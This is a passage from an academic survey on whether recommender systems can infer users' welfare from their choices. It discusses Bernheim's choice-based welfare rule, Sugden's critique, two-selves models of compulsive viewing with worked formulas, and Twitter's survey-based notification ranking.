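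The rule is hard to apply to a log for two reasons. The word "never" is too strict, because among thousands of evenings there will be one on which she picked the version with more adverts by mistake. The operator would have to allow a few exceptions and decide how many. More seriously, a log covers only the conditions that the operator created, so an operator can make its users' choices look unanimous by never varying those conditions. If autoplay has always been on and nobody ever asked her in the morning, the log will show that she chose clips every time, and the rule will rank clips above documentaries with no sign of ambiguity.

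### Which choices to leave out

Before applying the rule, an analyst may discard choices that do not deserve deference. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim wants to avoid this circularity. He separates direct judgements, which concern what someone cares about for its own sake, from indirect judgements, which concern the means of getting it. For example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, and she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Nothing is wrong with her ranking of the fruits, but the analyst can discard her choice of box because she was wrong about what was inside.

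An operator can collect evidence of this kind. Suppose the app occasionally asks the woman at 11 pm how long she means to stay. She answers fifteen minutes, stays two hours, and does the same most weeks. Her decision to open the app then rests on a false belief about how long she will stay. If the operator finds that her midnight choice of clips over the documentary rests on the same mistake, it can disregard that choice, which leaves only her 8 am choice of the documentary.

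The same test could also disqualify her morning choice. Perhaps she queues an hour-long video on glaciers at 8 am because she forgets how tired she will be, and gives up after ten minutes whenever she tries to watch it. In that case she misjudges the consequences in the morning, and discarding that choice would rank the clips first. An operator that looks for mistakes only in her midnight choices has largely decided the result in advance.

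A person who taps a thumbnail is guessing at the video from a picture and a title, much as Norma guesses at the fruit in a closed box. Bernheim's distinction therefore gives a reason to trust a tap less than a decision to keep watching. It doesn't make every later decision trustworthy. By the fourteenth clip, the viewer has a fair idea what the fifteenth will be like, but perhaps not how watching it will affect her Friday.

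If she knows exactly how the night will go and still picks the clips, Bernheim offers no ground for ignoring her. He denies that economic research has ever shown anyone to like something "too much". An analyst who thinks so merely disagrees with her about what makes a good life. To throw out her midnight choices because she is tired and tempted is to give the rested woman authority over the tired one, and that is a value judgement. (Models that divide a user into two selves make the same judgement openly.)

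Analysts also make a value judgement earlier, when they decide which features of a choice are mere conditions and which are part of the option itself. Autoplay is easy to classify as a condition. But suppose the user watches a film when her brother suggests it and skips it when the app does. An analyst who treats the source of the suggestion as irrelevant will find a reversal, while one who thinks that watching her brother's film is partly a way of keeping up with him will find two different options and no inconsistency.

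If nearly every choice concerns means and human reasoning is faulty everywhere, no choice will survive the test. Bernheim replies to this objection that the errors economists have found occur within limited domains. That is reasonable for groceries but less clearly so for a feed, where people choose quickly, often late at night, from options that someone else has arranged.

### The rational agent inside the person

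Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that most behavioural welfare economics wrongly assumes people have consistent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. Economists attribute the inconsistency to error and "purify" the choices by removing the error, expecting to recover those preferences. Thoma describes an elaborate example in which Bleichrodt and colleagues estimated people's attitudes to gambles from their choices, subtracted the effects of loss aversion (feeling a loss more keenly than an equal gain) and of distorted probabilities, and took the result as the measure of welfare. Engineers make a more modest correction when they adjust a log for people's tendency to click more on whatever is at the top of the screen. If they call the result what the user really likes, they are purifying choices in the same way.

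According to the three critics, this procedure assumes a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its wishes, but no psychologist has found such an agent. Sugden also considers the fallback position that the consistent preferences are those the person would have with perfect reasoning, information and willpower. He calls this improved person SuperReasoner, and doubts that her preferences would be consistent either. With all these powers, the woman could correctly count the hours until her alarm, but logic would not determine how much to enjoy a film about glaciers. If her preference between the documentary and the clips still varied with her mood, she would not be making any identifiable error.

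Thoma presents the two targets as a dilemma. If the hidden preferences are real mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe. Many people pay more for certainty than the standard theory of rational choice allows, and even if that is irrational, it isn't weakness of will. If the preferences are only hypothetical, they may not reflect the person's own view of her interests in any sense. Harsanyi's true preferences face this second problem, as the objections to informed advisers showed.

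Sugden makes the same criticism of Bernheim and Rangel. They admit that the choices they keep may conflict, but Sugden points out that their rule ranks one option above another only when those choices agree across contexts. He sees this ranking as an incomplete version of the same hidden preference.

Bernheim's later account answers much of this. He abandons the second premise and thinks people probably have no overall preference until something requires them to form one. At a given moment he might be worried about money, pleased with a recent success and a glass of wine, and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. When asked to choose or to rate his life, he weighs these feelings on the spot, and the weights vary with what is on his mind. On this view, the woman constructed both her midnight ranking and her 8 am ranking rather than recalling rankings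 she already had, and she may have made no mistake in either.

Thoma defends the rule on this reading by arguing that welfare depends on the fundamental attitudes from which a person reasons, well or badly, to her preferences. Agreement among the person's choices is then evidence that these attitudes favour one option, while persistent conflict may mean that they favour neither. This argument does not require an inner agent with a complete ranking, but it does require the person's fundamental attitudes to be steadier than her choices, and Bernheim's mosquito bite example suggests that the weight she gives those attitudes may be no steadier.

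### Who may overrule the user

The dispute matters because all sides want to avoid paternalism. For Thoma, this means that an economist should defer to a person's own view of what is good for her or what she wants, and override it only for the sake of other people. One can accept this without believing that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. Someone who thinks sleep is good for the woman whether or not she wants it can still say that the decision is hers, or that an outsider is likely to misjudge her life. Bernheim gives similar reasons and adds that only the woman herself has direct access to how she feels.

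Every welfarist proposal for recommenders faces the objection that it is paternalistic. A company that hides clips from a user because it has concluded that she would be better off asleep is making a decision for her that she never authorized it to make. The company knows little about her circumstances, and its conclusions will probably reflect its employees' tastes. The objection is strong when the user understands her options and the company simply disapproves of her choice.

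The anti-paternalist ideal is weaker as a defence of ranking by engagement. The operator has to put something first in the feed and decides whether autoplay is on, so it cannot avoid influencing what a user chooses. If it sets conditions that favour clips, then cites her choice of clips as a reason to serve more, it defers to her much less than it claims. The ideal seems to require at least asking her under other conditions as well, preferably ones in which the operator earns nothing from her answer.

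In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden counts a person as better off whenever the set of options open to her strictly expands, rather than ranking the outcomes she ends up with. He thinks economists should address citizens, not a planner acting on their behalf, and that each citizen can see that more opportunity is in her continuing interest, even if she doesn't yet know what she will want. By this criterion, adding a switch that turns autoplay off benefits everyone who can now use it, without anyone having to judge whether they should use it.

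Some people dispute that more options always help. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported in 2000 that shoppers offered 24 jams to taste were far less likely to buy one than shoppers offered six, though a later meta-analysis found an average effect of about zero across many such experiments. Self-control is a harder problem. If the woman can lock herself out of the app each morning until the next day, she gains an option at 8 am and loses several at midnight. Her options have not strictly expanded, so the criterion does not determine whether the lock makes her better off. Sugden's view suits someone who regards her midnight wishes as being as much her own as her morning ones, but many people who use their phones late at night don't see their wishes that way.

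The opportunity criterion has a further limit for recommenders, because a ranking reorders a catalogue without adding to it. If users can still find every video by searching, two feeds offer the same opportunities, even if one ranks a documentary first and the other ranks it nine hundredth. One could count only the options a user is likely to notice, but someone would then have to decide which options deserve her notice, and the criterion was supposed to avoid that question.

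Opportunity is a more natural criterion for the choice between recommenders than for the choice between items. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tests whether choosing between recommenders improves consumers' welfare. He first elicits people's preferences and then has them choose with the help of personalised algorithms. When the algorithm optimised for the user's utility alone, people picked options of higher expected value to them. Judging the results by preferences measured beforehand relies on an assumption that Sugden rejects, but it provides a standard that the recommender did not produce. Users also need to know what they are choosing between, and they may not. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites work by Dokoupil and Peska in which users' ideas of a recommender's objectives differed substantially from what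 the system optimised.

*From Engagement to Empowerment* (2026) proposes a related standard, the capability approach, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. The proposal is meant for recommenders that affect access to jobs and education, where the case for it is clearest. A job-seeker who never sees suitable vacancies loses opportunities, whatever she clicks on. But an operator must first judge which abilities matter, so this approach departs further from the user's own choices than Sugden's does.

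### Two senses of "preference"

Some of the disagreement may arise because "preference" has two senses. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, uses Daniel Hausman's example of Jill, who has promised her husband to stay sober and drinks water with dinner. It is equally natural to say that she preferred wine but kept her promise and that, given her promise, she preferred water. Following Chris Heathwood, Fanciullo explains this by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A genuine desire involves being attracted to something or excited by it. A behavioural desire is only a disposition to get something, such as the desire that leads someone to visit a dentist she dreads. Genuine preferences depend only on a person's genuine desires and aversions, while behavioural preferences depend on everything that motivates her.

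He argues that behavioural preferences are closely connected only with choice, and genuine preferences only with welfare, whereas economists want to link choice to welfare. If he is right, revealed preference theory fails because it treats what moves people as what benefits them. Appealing to a perfectly rational self does not help, because even a perfectly rational person may prefer something for someone else's sake.

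A model trained on taps and minutes predicts behavioural preferences. It counts a video the woman loves, one she watches out of loyalty to a friend's struggling channel, and a clip she lets run while half asleep in the same way. Fanciullo's distinction between behavioural and genuine preferences shows what the model misses, but it doesn't always support the critics of engagement. The woman may be charmed by the clips and queue the documentary because she feels she ought to. In that case she genuinely prefers the clips, and her seemingly considered choice in the morning is like choosing to go to the dentist.

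### Recommender research without a theory of welfare

Khosrowi and Beck apply this debate to recommenders. They call the usual justification for these systems welfare consequentialist, because it ranks results by how well they satisfy preferences, and they judge it "severely undertheorized and defective". The justification lacks an account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and most of the research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. They challenge, on several connected grounds, the assumption that recommenders have genuine information about such preferences at all. The paper discusses performativity, self-fulfilling prediction and feedback loops, and ends by outlining a joint research programme with other disciplines.

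Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) similarly complain that modern recommenders, despite newer techniques, still treat behaviour as truth and preference as stable ground truth. The economics above shows how much a designer would have to supply to defend that practice, and some parts are easier to supply than others.

Experiments can partly test whether users' taps reflect their preferences. A designer can turn autoplay off for a random group of users, change the order of the items, or ask for choices in the morning, and see which results stay the same. Where they do, as with the adverts, the claim that users prefer one thing to another is fairly well supported. This is not proof, because even perfectly consistent choices need not come from a preference. Bernheim mentions a result by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti that someone who chooses by going down a checklist satisfies the Weak Axiom, and that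 her choices look exactly like those of a person maximising her utility.

Samuelson's shopper did not raise the problem of self-fulfilling prediction, because nobody rearranged the shop after each of her purchases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use "performativity" to mean that predictions influence what they predict. Machine learning long ignored this because it treated the world as static. Acting on such a prediction can make it come true or make it fail. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, stress that some systems steer the world towards certain outcomes in this way.

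Suppose a woman likes clips and documentaries equally, and taps either one 10% of the time when it is first on her screen and 2% of the time when it is tenth. By chance, an early version of the model rates clips slightly higher, so it puts a clip first and a documentary tenth. After a thousand screens, the log has about 100 taps on clips and 20 on documentaries. A model trained on that log without allowing for position will estimate that she likes clips five times as much. It will keep clips first and documentaries tenth, so its predicted tap rates of 10% and 2% will be correct. Recommenders are usually tested on accuracy, and that test would not show the designer that anything was wrong.

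If the designer swaps the two items on a random share of screens, documentaries at the top also get 10%, and the supposed preference disappears. Random swaps can therefore correct for the effect of what people are shown, although some people will occasionally see a worse guess. If months of clips have given her a taste for them, swapping won't undo it. Her preference would then be real by any behavioural test, and the model would have helped produce it. Data on her present taps can't settle whether satisfying that preference benefits her, because the answer depends on how one judges changes in what people want.

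If Bernheim is right that people construct preferences as they choose, there may be no fact about what a user prefers that is independent of how the preference is elicited, and a feed is one way of eliciting it. A designer cannot solve this by measuring better. The reasonable response is to make weaker claims, such as that users reject heavy advertising under every condition tried, and to admit that their choices don't establish a preference between the documentary and the clips.

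Experiments help least with the step from preference to welfare. A designer can ask users whether they watched a video from attraction or duty, and can check whether they had false beliefs about how the evening would go. But somebody has to decide that choices made from attraction count as evidence of welfare and those made from duty don't, or that an informed choice made at midnight should stand. Khosrowi and Beck complain that recommender research has mostly made such decisions without noticing. A designer could at least write the decision down, so that users and critics know which of the woman's choices the system treats as evidence of her good and which it ignores.

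## Models of a user with two selves

An analyst can make explicit which of a person's choices count toward welfare by modeling the person as two selves. In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a forward-looking self that cares about long-term benefits and a short-sighted self that wants gratification now and often gets its way. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, applied this idea to online platforms, calling the impulsive self system 1 and the thoughtful one system 2. The names come from psychology, but the model requires only that the two selves conflict. It defines welfare as system 2's utility and gives no weight to system 1's enjoyment.

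Their opening example is a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. She hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else, but he could conclude that she loves chips and refill it. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in the model wants its users to be as well off as possible but can observe only what they do, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed.

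### One session, step by step

A user watches a series of videos. After each one, system 1 reacts first, and if the video appealed to it, she goes straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay or leave. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app in the first place, and it takes into account that she may have trouble stopping. Four quantities describe her situation:

- v is the average value of a video to system 2 while it still wants more.
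- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time that one video takes.
- q is the chance, after each video, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance, after each video, that system 1 carries on to the next.

Kleinberg and colleagues call q the "span" of the content and p its "moreishness", a British word for the quality that makes people want more.

The session has two parts. In the first, system 2 still wants more, and the user stays whichever self is in control. This part ends after each video with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. She gains v from each video but gives up W, which makes the first part worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

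In the second part, system 2 has had enough. The videos are now worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when one of them fails to hook system 1. She watches a first unwanted video with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on. The sum p + p² + p³ + … equals p/(1 − p), and each of these videos costs her W. Adding the two parts gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

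expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, she does not open the app, and both utility and length are zero.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. She then wants five videos on average and gains 2 from each. Only p varies in the table.

| p | Unwanted videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
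| 10/11 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | none, she stays away | 0 | 0 |

An operator that gradually made this feed more compulsive would see sessions grow from five videos to fifteen before the user quit entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. They also prove that when only p can vary, the feed with the longest sessions always gives the user zero utility.

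The model poorly describes the woman who opens the app at 11 pm for one video and watches fourteen. If she wants one video and typically watches thirteen more, p is 13/14, and with the same v and W her utility is 2 − 13 = −11. The model implies that she would never open the app. She opens it because she expects a short session. If she believed p was 0.5, she would expect a utility of 2 − 1 = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2 estimates the value of a visit correctly, so nobody who uses the platform can be worse off for it on average. This makes the model somewhat favorable to platforms, because it leaves out users who keep misjudging how long they will watch.

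### Four feeds with the same session length

Session length rises with q and also with p, while v affects it only by determining whether she visits at all. An operator that tests a change and sees sessions grow from five videos to six therefore can't tell what it has done. Four different changes to the original feed, all with W = 1, would give the same result:

| Change | v | q | p | Session length | Utility |
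|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original feed) | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest longer | 3 | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| More compulsive and more valuable | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 11 |
| More compulsive only | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Padded out | 2.5 | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Two of these changes help her and two harm her. A charity that built a browser plug-in to reorder the feed for her benefit would have the same difficulty if it could observe only her behaviour.

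The third feed in the table is Kleinberg and colleagues' reason for not treating all compulsiveness as bad. What grabs someone's attention is often also what she values: a well-told history programme is harder to turn off than a dull one. They model this by letting the value of each video rise with p, so that v = v₀ + αp, where α measures how much value comes with the extra pull. If α is greater than W(1 − q), some compulsiveness is good for the user, and her utility is highest at

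p = 1 − √(W(1 − q)/α)

With v₀ = 3, α = 0.8 and the other numbers as before, the best p for the user is 0.5, which gives her a utility of 11. She watches one unwanted video per session, but the better videos more than make up for it. Raising p further makes sessions longer but lowers her utility. An operator that maximised session length would push p to about 0.93, where sessions last nearly nineteen videos and her utility is back to zero.

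*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the broader claim that clicks and views, especially where people produce a great many of them, disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, this means p is high. That may well be true of short clips late at night, but p can differ between kinds of content, so a high p would need evidence in each case.

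### When nobody is in conflict

The padded feed harms the user even though p is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues' example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one available for the user, it differs from the best feed in at least one of two ways: it is more compulsive or, like the padded series, it holds her interest for longer with less valuable items.

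Engagement and utility can also diverge because users have different tastes. Suppose that 80 out of 100 users prefer popular films and 20 prefer obscure ones, and that the operator doesn't yet know which users prefer which. Users get 10 units of utility from watching a film of the kind they prefer, and those who prefer obscure films get 2 from watching a popular one. If the home screen offers only popular films, perhaps 76 of the first group and 16 of the second will watch one, for a total of 92 viewings and 792 units of utility. If the operator replaces some of the popular films with obscure ones, perhaps 72 of the first group and 19 of the second will watch a film they prefer. Viewings fall to 91, but utility rises to 910.

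An operator that counts viewings would keep the popular screen. Everyone in this example chooses sensibly, including the 16 people who settle for a mediocre film because it is better than none, so a gap between engagement and utility does not by itself show that users are acting on impulse. The mixed screen also lets the operator learn who likes what, so it can later give each group more of what it prefers. In a formal model of this problem, a platform that gives enough weight to the future can start with a mix and come close to both the best possible utility and the best possible engagement without measuring utility.

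Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement does little harm if no available content is very compulsive and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose p is never above 0.05, every v is within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed for the user keeps her watching for about five videos. By their formula, maximising session length then loses at most about 1.2, out of a utility of about 10. Some specialised services may meet these conditions, but a general video app that mixes lectures with celebrity gossip probably doesn't.

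### Finding out which feed one has

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to learn more than session length can show. An operator could survey a small number of users to check whether changes that lengthen sessions also make users happier with those sessions. It could also ask users how long they want to stay and compare their answers with how long they actually stay. In the model, the difference is p/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 a user who wants to watch five videos watches fourteen. The researchers warn against simply minimising this difference, because someone who has quit in disgust has no unwanted viewing, and because even the best feed may lead to some.

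Counting visitors also helps, because people differ in what else they could be doing. A user whose evenings are full of things she enjoys might have W = 2.6. On the original feed, her utility is 5 × 0.4 = 2, so she visits. If p rises to 0.5, she watches an average of one unwanted video, which reduces her utility by 2.6, more than the 2 she gained before, so she stops coming. A user with W = 1 keeps visiting and watches longer. An operator that looked only at the sessions of people who still came would see average length rise from five to six and might think the change had succeeded.

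Some design features, such as suggested breaks, test more directly whether a user stays because she wants to. The model treats a break as a dull item that neither hooks system 1 nor uses up system 2's interest. If every tenth item in the feed with p = 0.9 were a break, sessions would fall from fourteen items to about ten, and the user's utility would rise from 1 to about 5. In the feed with p = 0, the same breaks would lower her utility only from 10 to 9.4. A user who leaves as soon as a break appears was probably not staying because she wanted to.

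Showing more thumbnails gives system 2 a better choice, but it also makes it more likely that one of them triggers system 1. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three thumbnails and 65% with ten. An operator that picks the number by testing for engagement will tend to show too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case in which it would show too few.

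### Return visits as evidence

Later models keep the divided user but look for signs of her utility in different data. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses the timing of her return visits. The researchers, who worked at Meta's AI laboratory, FAIR, doubt that likes, shares and watch time show whether a user was pursuing her own goals or acting on impulse. In their model, a merely gripping session may bring her back soon, but its effect fades quickly, whereas a useful session makes her more likely to return even long afterwards. The recommender can therefore try to learn utility from the lasting effect.

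This fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where system 2 controls whether she visits and system 1 can take over only after she arrives. But her decision to visit shows only that she expects to gain something, not how much. She would return every night to either the feed that gives her 10 or the feed that gives her 1, unless she sometimes had something better to do.

Habit is a bigger problem. If the woman opens the app at 11 pm out of habit, her visits will continue long after each session, and Agarwal and colleagues interpret that pattern as utility. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model but say it may be a major cause of overuse. They also mention that clips embedded in other services can draw someone in before system 2 makes a decision.

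According to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. But the study estimates only how recommendations affect what people choose. It makes no precise claim about welfare because the mechanisms behind those choices can have different welfare interpretations.

### Ratings as evidence

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, are concerned with which item a person chooses and less with how long she stays. They give each item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value that she gets from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

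choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and differs from person to person. Ratings follow the same formula with a larger λ, because Anwar and colleagues assume that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. This assumption lets them separate the two scores. If someone often picks a type of video but rates it poorly, the model attributes her choices to temptation.

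The model also includes an outside option, whatever the user could do instead of using the platform. One author ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author later watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

The table uses λ = 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, roughly the typical values in the authors' simulations. The other numbers are invented.

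| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Lively science video | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Run of clips | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | – |
| Going to sleep | 9 | 2 | 3.75 | – |

If she would otherwise scroll another app, recommending the documentary fails because the app has a higher choice score than the documentary, so she leaves and gets 1. The science video is less enriching than the documentary but tempting enough to keep her, and she gets 6. If she would otherwise sleep, the documentary is the better recommendation even though she turns it down, because she then puts the phone down and gets 9, while the science video would keep her up.

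Adding an item to the screen can also harm the user. If the clips appear beside the science video, she will choose them and get 3. Someone with no self-control problem could ignore an extra option and lose almost nothing, so recommender designers usually see no danger in offering more.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform has full knowledge of the items and of how likely each outside option is, its best strategy is to recommend in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user would get from the outside option if they turned the item down. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, they compared this method with recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone and temptation alone. Their method did best in every case they reported, even when it had to estimate the scores from past choices and ratings. When the platform's items were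 generally better for users than the alternatives, the click-based recommender beat the ratings-based one because it kept users from leaving for something worse.

They then used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films a system recommended or which of those each person turned down, so they simulated the recommendations and choices. They assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect enrichment alone, estimated temptation from the simulated choices, and ran another 50 simulated rounds of viewing. Their method again did best. They take this as proof that it works for "real items by real users", but the choices came from simulated users who followed the same rule that the method assumes. The test shows that the method can exploit the difference between enrichment and temptation if that difference exists and ratings reveal it, but it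 can't show that people who rate a solemn film highly gained more from it than from a comedy.

The method also requires an estimate of how enriching the user's alternatives are. The authors suggest brief surveys about what people do off the platform. An average answer would be of limited use at 11 pm, when the right recommendation depends on whether the user would otherwise go to sleep or open another app.

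### What it costs a user to teach the system

Users can also try to improve their own feeds by ignoring things they don't want to see again. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how patient they have to be for this to work. In his model, a user's system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and her system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and updates its guess about what sort of user she is. The evidence of her interests is therefore whether she accepts an item, and the time she then spends on it can mislead.

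Shirali gives the example of a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The songs keep her listening for longer, so playing them serves the algorithm's objective. She can train it to stop by refusing them, but each time she gives up a song she would have benefited from. This is harder if other listeners do want the singer's songs, because the algorithm initially predicts that she is like them.

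Let r(calm) and r(singer) be the reward she gets from each kind of music. If occasional refusals are not enough to change the algorithm's mind, it is worth her while to refuse the singer consistently only if she looks far enough ahead:

horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

The horizon is roughly the number of recommendations over which she cares about the results. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she needs a horizon of more than five recommendations to hold out. If the singer is worth 9.5, she needs more than twenty, because she loses 9.5 instead of 8 by turning down a song now, and gains only 0.5 instead of 2 from each calm song she gets later. A user with a shorter horizon accepts whatever best serves the algorithm's objective, so the algorithm keeps playing it.

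Shirali finds that a button for showing disinterest shortens the horizon, even though pressing it takes a little effort and brings her no direct benefit. Suppose that the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does, and that pressing the button subtracts 1 from her reward. With rewards of 10 and 8, the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she can tell the algorithm what she wants without turning down every song.

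This is a useful argument for making such buttons easy to find and having the system respond to them. Shirali also assumes, generously, that users know how much each item is worth to them and can stop to decide before each one. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users cannot pause like this while system 1 is hooked. Shirali's model shows what could make steering easier, but he does not test it on real users, so we can't tell from it how many would make the effort.

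### Which self counts

All these models favour the patient self. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two conflicting sets of preferences, but choose to treat system 2's as her actual ones. Anwar and colleagues say enrichment is whatever users genuinely want to optimise, and leave open whether that means stated preferences, long-term benefits or something else.

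The choice greatly affects the results. At p = 0.9, the user watches nine videos that are worth nothing to system 2. Suppose each gives system 1 half a point of pleasure, and this pleasure counts as much as anything else. Each video then leaves her half a point worse off on balance, and the session is worth at least 5.5 points instead of 1. If each gave 2 points of pleasure, every extra video would be a net gain, and the well-meaning operator ought to make the feed more compulsive. A hedonist would count this pleasure whichever self had it.

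System 2 is the only part of the user in the model that considers the evening as a whole, while system 1 reacts to one video at a time. This is a reason to let system 2 decide when to stop, but it doesn't justify leaving system 1's pleasure out of the calculation. A sensible planner would include her own enjoyment in the value of a video. The model's conclusions about overuse then depend on whether the last nine videos are as worthless as it assumes, which is an empirical question about people.

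The patient self can also be a poor judge of the user's welfare. Some people plan to answer email every evening and regard any film as a lapse. In the model, such a person has a high W, so an operator that served her system 2 would help her work through the evening. The planner's wishes can also change with context. Shirali's music listener finds certain songs distracting at work but wants them when she is relaxing, so a recommender that had learned to withhold them would wrongly do so on her free evenings.

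Field studies have documented self-control problems on social media, so the conflict in these models is real. But that doesn't show that one of the two selves is a consistent agent who knows what is good for her. The objection that psychologists have found no rational agent inside the person applies fully to system 2.

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a person who sometimes deliberates and picks the best option, and otherwise chooses at random, with more eye-catching options more likely to be chosen. Suppose a user is choosing between a documentary and clips that are three times as eye-catching. If she deliberates 40% of the time and always picks the documentary when she does, she will choose the documentary 55% of the time and the clips 45%. The paper proves that the model has a unique representation, so someone with enough data about her choices could in principle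 separate the deliberate part from the random part. That would still not show that the deliberate part should determine how she spends her evening, since she may be choosing the documentary out of duty.

Anwar and colleagues reply to the charge of paternalism. They say that their recommender only uncovers wishes that temptation hides and doesn't impose an outside morality. Any recommender must serve one self or the other, so they see the designer as choosing between two parts of the user, not overruling her. They suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement. They argue that, on the two-selves view, users would always choose their system because it serves the self that makes the choice.

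The offer is a good idea. If a woman asks an app to hold back clips on work nights, she has authorised it to do so, which answers much of the objection to a company deciding for her. But the prediction that everyone would accept depends on when the operator asks, which gives the operator a large say in which self answers. On a Sunday afternoon, the patient self would presumably answer. At midnight, between two clips, the other self might, and by the same reasoning it would choose the engagement-based feed.

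The prediction must also be falsifiable. Some people would probably choose the engagement-based feed on a calm afternoon, because they know what they like and don't mind losing some sleep. If Anwar and colleagues attributed every such choice to temptation, none could count as evidence against their view. They have not reported offering the choice to anyone.

Even a user who accepts may want to change her mind at midnight. If she can switch feeds at once, her earlier decision protects her only until she is tempted. If she can't, the operator is enforcing what she wanted on Sunday over what she wants tonight, even though she may have a good reason to stay up, such as a cancelled meeting. A ten-minute delay before the switch takes effect would be a reasonable compromise, because many impulses would pass in that time and someone with a good reason could wait.

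Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that users' voluntary use of breaks could show whether they want this sort of help. If more people add breaks to their feeds as a platform optimises for engagement, the operator can infer that it is lengthening sessions at its users' expense. These users have chosen what their patient self prefers, so nobody has to assume on their behalf that the patient self is the true one.

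## Ranking by survey answers at Twitter and other platforms

Users can also tell a platform what they want by rejecting an item or answering a question about it. These signals are more explicit than clicks but much rarer, so the operator has to work out what they imply about the items that nobody rejected or rated. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a statistical method for this and tried it on data from millions of Twitter users. They applied it to notifications, such as an alert that several accounts had liked the same tweet, not to the main feed.

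### Inferring value from one button

The method treats value as a hidden quantity, V, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if she doesn't. Twitter can't observe V, only what she does, such as clicking, replying or retweeting. The method aims to estimate the probability that she values the notification, given everything she did with it, and to rank by this estimate instead of by hand-picked weights. Psychologists use the same kind of model to measure intelligence and personality.

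Designers can't infer V from behaviour alone, because the same clicks are consistent with many accounts of what people value. They therefore pick one behaviour, called the anchor, and assume how it relates to V. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose the "See less often" button in Twitter's notifications tab and assumed that users never press it on a notification they value. They also assumed that users value half of all notifications, though changing this figure mostly rescales the results.

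Suppose, with invented figures, that users press the button on 1% of all notifications. They never press it on the half they value, so they must press it on 2% of the half they don't. If they press it on only 0.1% of the notifications they retweet, about one in twenty of those must be unvalued (0.1 ÷ 2), and retweeting gets a score of 0.95. In general:

P(V = 1 | behaviour) = 1 − (button rate with that behaviour) ÷ (2 × overall button rate)

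This works only if a user who doesn't value a notification is equally likely to press the button whatever else she did with it. Twitter's data didn't fit that assumption. Clicking got a score of −1.19, which is impossible for a probability. By the formula, that score means users pressed the button more than four times as often on notifications they had clicked as on notifications in general. This is probably because users often have to open a notification to find out that they don't want it.

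The researchers then drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which behaviours depend on which. When they included only the necessary links, such as clicking before replying, most behaviours still counted as evidence against value. The scores became plausible once the researchers let the chance of pressing the button also depend on whether the user had clicked on the notification or opened it from her phone's home screen.

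| Behaviour | Score with no links | Score in the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | −1.19 | 0.65 |
| Clicking a link in the tweet | −0.30 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Liking | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.68 | 0.96 |
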